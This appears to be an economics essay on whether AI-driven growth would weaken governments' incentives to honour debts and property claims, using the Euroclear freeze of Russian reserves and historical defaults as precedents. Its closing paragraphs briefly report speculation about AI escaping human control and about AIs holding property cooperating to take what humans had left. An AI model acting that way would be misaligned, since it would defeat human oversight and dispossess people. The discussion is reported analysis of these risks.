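So far, rich countries have generally borrowed more as they have grown. The OECD's members owe a record amount although they are richer than ever. Voters usually want more public services than they are willing to pay for in taxes, and a larger economy has not changed that. We can only guess whether they would still behave this way if income grew by 30 per cent a year.

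Building advanced AI also makes a country more dependent on foreigners for a time. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of their oil, not their workers. The owners of all natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, but that figure understates their bargaining power, because withholding something essential can do much more harm than its usual price would suggest.

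Fast growth could also let investors punish a government sooner. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. The investor's capital there grows to twice the amount in the country that raised taxes in about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in a year at a 100 per cent return. A government that seized foreigners' AI shares might lose new investment just as fast, although Trammell and Patel discuss taxes, not default.

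This protects creditors only if they have somewhere else to invest. If one country had much better AI than the rest, investors might accept bad treatment there because they would earn less elsewhere, much as buyers of Treasuries had few good alternatives in 1933. Foreign suppliers and investors would therefore have the most influence while several countries were competing to build AI, and much less if one of them pulled far ahead.

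### Coercion and Russia's frozen reserves

Creditors' governments have used force only against states much weaker than themselves. AI could make some states even harder to coerce. Trammell and Patel warn that in a capital-driven economy, the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it. This is a forecast from a growth model, and the historical evidence supports only the claim that strong debtors have had little to fear from military force.

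Strong states can also block the claims of a creditor that has a large army. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about €290 billion of Russia's money, according to *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw 2026). Other estimates range from €260 billion to €300 billion. Balliauw finds it puzzling that Russia had not brought most of the money home beforehand.

Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and central banks and passes on the payments. When one of Russia's bonds matures, the borrower pays Euroclear, which keeps the cash. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put its sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion. They earned €2.3 billion in interest over those six months. By then, Euroclear had paid the European Union about €6.6 billion of its profits on the assets, and the EU uses that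 money to help Ukraine.

The freeze at first needed the unanimous approval of EU governments every six months. In December 2025 they removed that requirement by majority vote. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer to Russia's central bank until three conditions are met:

1. Russia ends the war.
2. It pays Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction.
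3. Its actions no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy.

The regulation leaves Russia with a claim against Euroclear but declares that the accumulated cash does "not belong to the Central Bank of Russia". It also bars courts in the EU from enforcing any foreign judgment that Russia wins over the ban. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) calls the freeze effectively permanent and argues that the EU stretched its economic powers to pursue foreign policy.

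Russia has nuclear weapons but has not been able to collect the money a Moscow court awarded its central bank. On 15 May 2026 the court ordered Euroclear to pay the bank 18.17 trillion roubles, or about €200 billion, according to Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages, keeps Russian assets frozen* (2026). Euroclear lost its appeal in July but still refuses to pay. Such rulings could let Russian claimants seize only what Euroclear owns in Russia or in countries friendly to Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Firm Wins $194M Lawsuit Against Euroclear in Moscow* (2026). The central bank is also challenging the regulation that froze its assets in the EU's court, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

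The freeze has had little visible effect on Europe's credit. The rating agency Fitch confirmed Euroclear's AA rating in July 2026. Foreign holdings of US Treasuries grew by 2.3 per cent in the year to June, according to Voronoi's *Top Foreign Holders of U.S. Debt* (2026), so foreigners as a group have not moved out of Western government debt. China has reduced its holdings, perhaps partly because it fears a similar freeze, but it may also hold some Treasuries through financial centres such as Belgium.

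European governments have still not taken the Russian assets. In December 2025 they chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the assets to back a loan. Euroclear welcomed the decision in its annual report and wrote that property rights had "held firm". In August 2026 four countries renewed the push to use the assets. In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that including the assets in talks on the bloc's next budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The European Commission proposed another loan of €45 billion, but leaders failed to agree on it on 26 November (Arab News, 2026, *EU leaders split over budget spending and a $49 billion loan*).

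The Russian case is direct evidence that governments can block a very large claim for years with little apparent harm to themselves. It applies to AI by analogy, because a foreign fund's shares in an American AI company are within reach of American law, much as Russia's bonds are within reach of Belgian law. But Russia had started a war, and a peaceful investor might get much more sympathy from other countries. The EU froze the reserves for political reasons, not to save money, so a bond that costs a state almost nothing to honour is still at risk if the state quarrels with its owner.

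### Domestic creditors and other owners of wealth

A state made rich by AI could afford to compensate its own banks and savers for a default, so foreigners would lose the protection described by the domestic theory. But if the whole debt were only 9 per cent of national income, a selective default would save very little and would make sense mainly as a way to punish a rival.

Wealth owners might also defend one another's claims. A government that cancels foreigners' AI shares today could cancel residents' shares tomorrow, so residents have some reason to object. Trammell and Ho say taxes already work this way. If one rich person cheats, the others keep paying for a legal system that punishes him, partly because it would punish them too if they stopped. But they caution that owners could renegotiate an arrangement that relied only on their cooperation.

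The record gives this argument limited support. Wealthy Americans did not unite to defend gold clauses in 1933, because many owed gold-clause debts themselves. In the same decade, Germany paid Dutch and Swiss bondholders while giving Americans much less. Owners seem to defend claims that resemble their own, and a government can often treat one group badly without alarming the rest.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi adds that governments have commonly expropriated groups with great wealth but little power. Foreign funds with large AI holdings could fit that description, as could ordinary citizens who owned shares but whose work was no longer needed.

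### Voters and workers after full automation

Some economists and political scientists believe democracy spread because industry needed many workers, who could organise and strike. If so, people whose labour has no value might lose their political influence and then their benefits. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also get power from their ability to do damage, and that societies could deliberately keep such power widely shared. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom thezvi quotes, expects humans to lose that kind of power too, because machines would also be better at violence.

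Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Pensions in rich countries are an imperfect precedent for supporting people whose labour has no value, because the elderly vote in large numbers, most paid taxes for decades, and workers expect to need the same pensions one day.

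Trammell and Ho's full ranking of schemes by citizens' control over capital has five steps. The table's last column is not part of the ranking and is an inference from how governments have broken other claims.

| Scheme, from least control to most | What citizens control | How they could lose the income |
|---|---|---|
| Charity from the owners of AI | Nothing | The owners stop giving |
| Basic income | Their votes | The legislature changes the law |
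| State wealth fund | Their votes, which decide how the state uses its shares | The legislature spends the dividends, as in Alaska |
| Privately owned shares | Votes in the company, and dividends paid directly to them | The state taxes or seizes the shares |
| Shares with kill switches | The same, plus a device that can shut down some machines | The state disables the switches first |

A wealth fund has an advantage over a basic income if companies move abroad, because the state still receives dividends. Private shareholders have the same advantage. A kill switch would replace the strike by letting people stop some machines even after nobody needed their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. They include it to show what full control would involve.

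Governments could instead pay everyone cash and let them buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons not to leave this to individuals. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few very rich people, so each person's shares also benefit others. And a large fund may get better returns, because many private companies are closed to small investors.

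People without any power would depend on generosity, which could cost little. In thezvi's view, a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort if humans remained in control of a hugely productive economy. The fixed basic income also costs little, at 0.7 per cent of national income.

### Courts and the survival of property rights

Courts have helped creditors most when a state had property or payments within a foreign judge's reach. AI would change little for holders of US Treasuries, whose bonds are already under American law. Shareholders in AI companies are better protected, because their shares are property. A government that relied on another's promise to share AI profits would normally have no court to go to. The closest precedent is the Allies' war debts, which went unpaid even though they were fixed sums rather than a growing share of the debtors' income.

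Several critics doubt that property rights would survive. Thezvi lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel mostly leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, stay in control of their decisions and have their claims respected indefinitely. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI with fantastic abilities would still obey today's property laws. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that property rights have not survived changes this large in the past.

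Habryka is right about some revolutions, such as Russia's, but most defaults have cost lenders only part of their money. The historical cases cannot settle whether AI would be more like a revolution or an ordinary default.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more radical objection, comparing a legal claim on a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. He is worried about an AI that nobody controls, not a government that refuses to pay. If humans lost control of AI, the state that made the promise might no longer have any power, and its creditors would be in the same position as those who lent to the Confederacy.

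Guive Assadi and others have suggested giving AI systems property so that they have a stake in the legal system that protects human owners. The proposal extends the idea that owners defend one another's claims. Thezvi objects that AIs would invest better than people and eventually own nearly everything. They might then cooperate to take what humans had left while still respecting one another's property.
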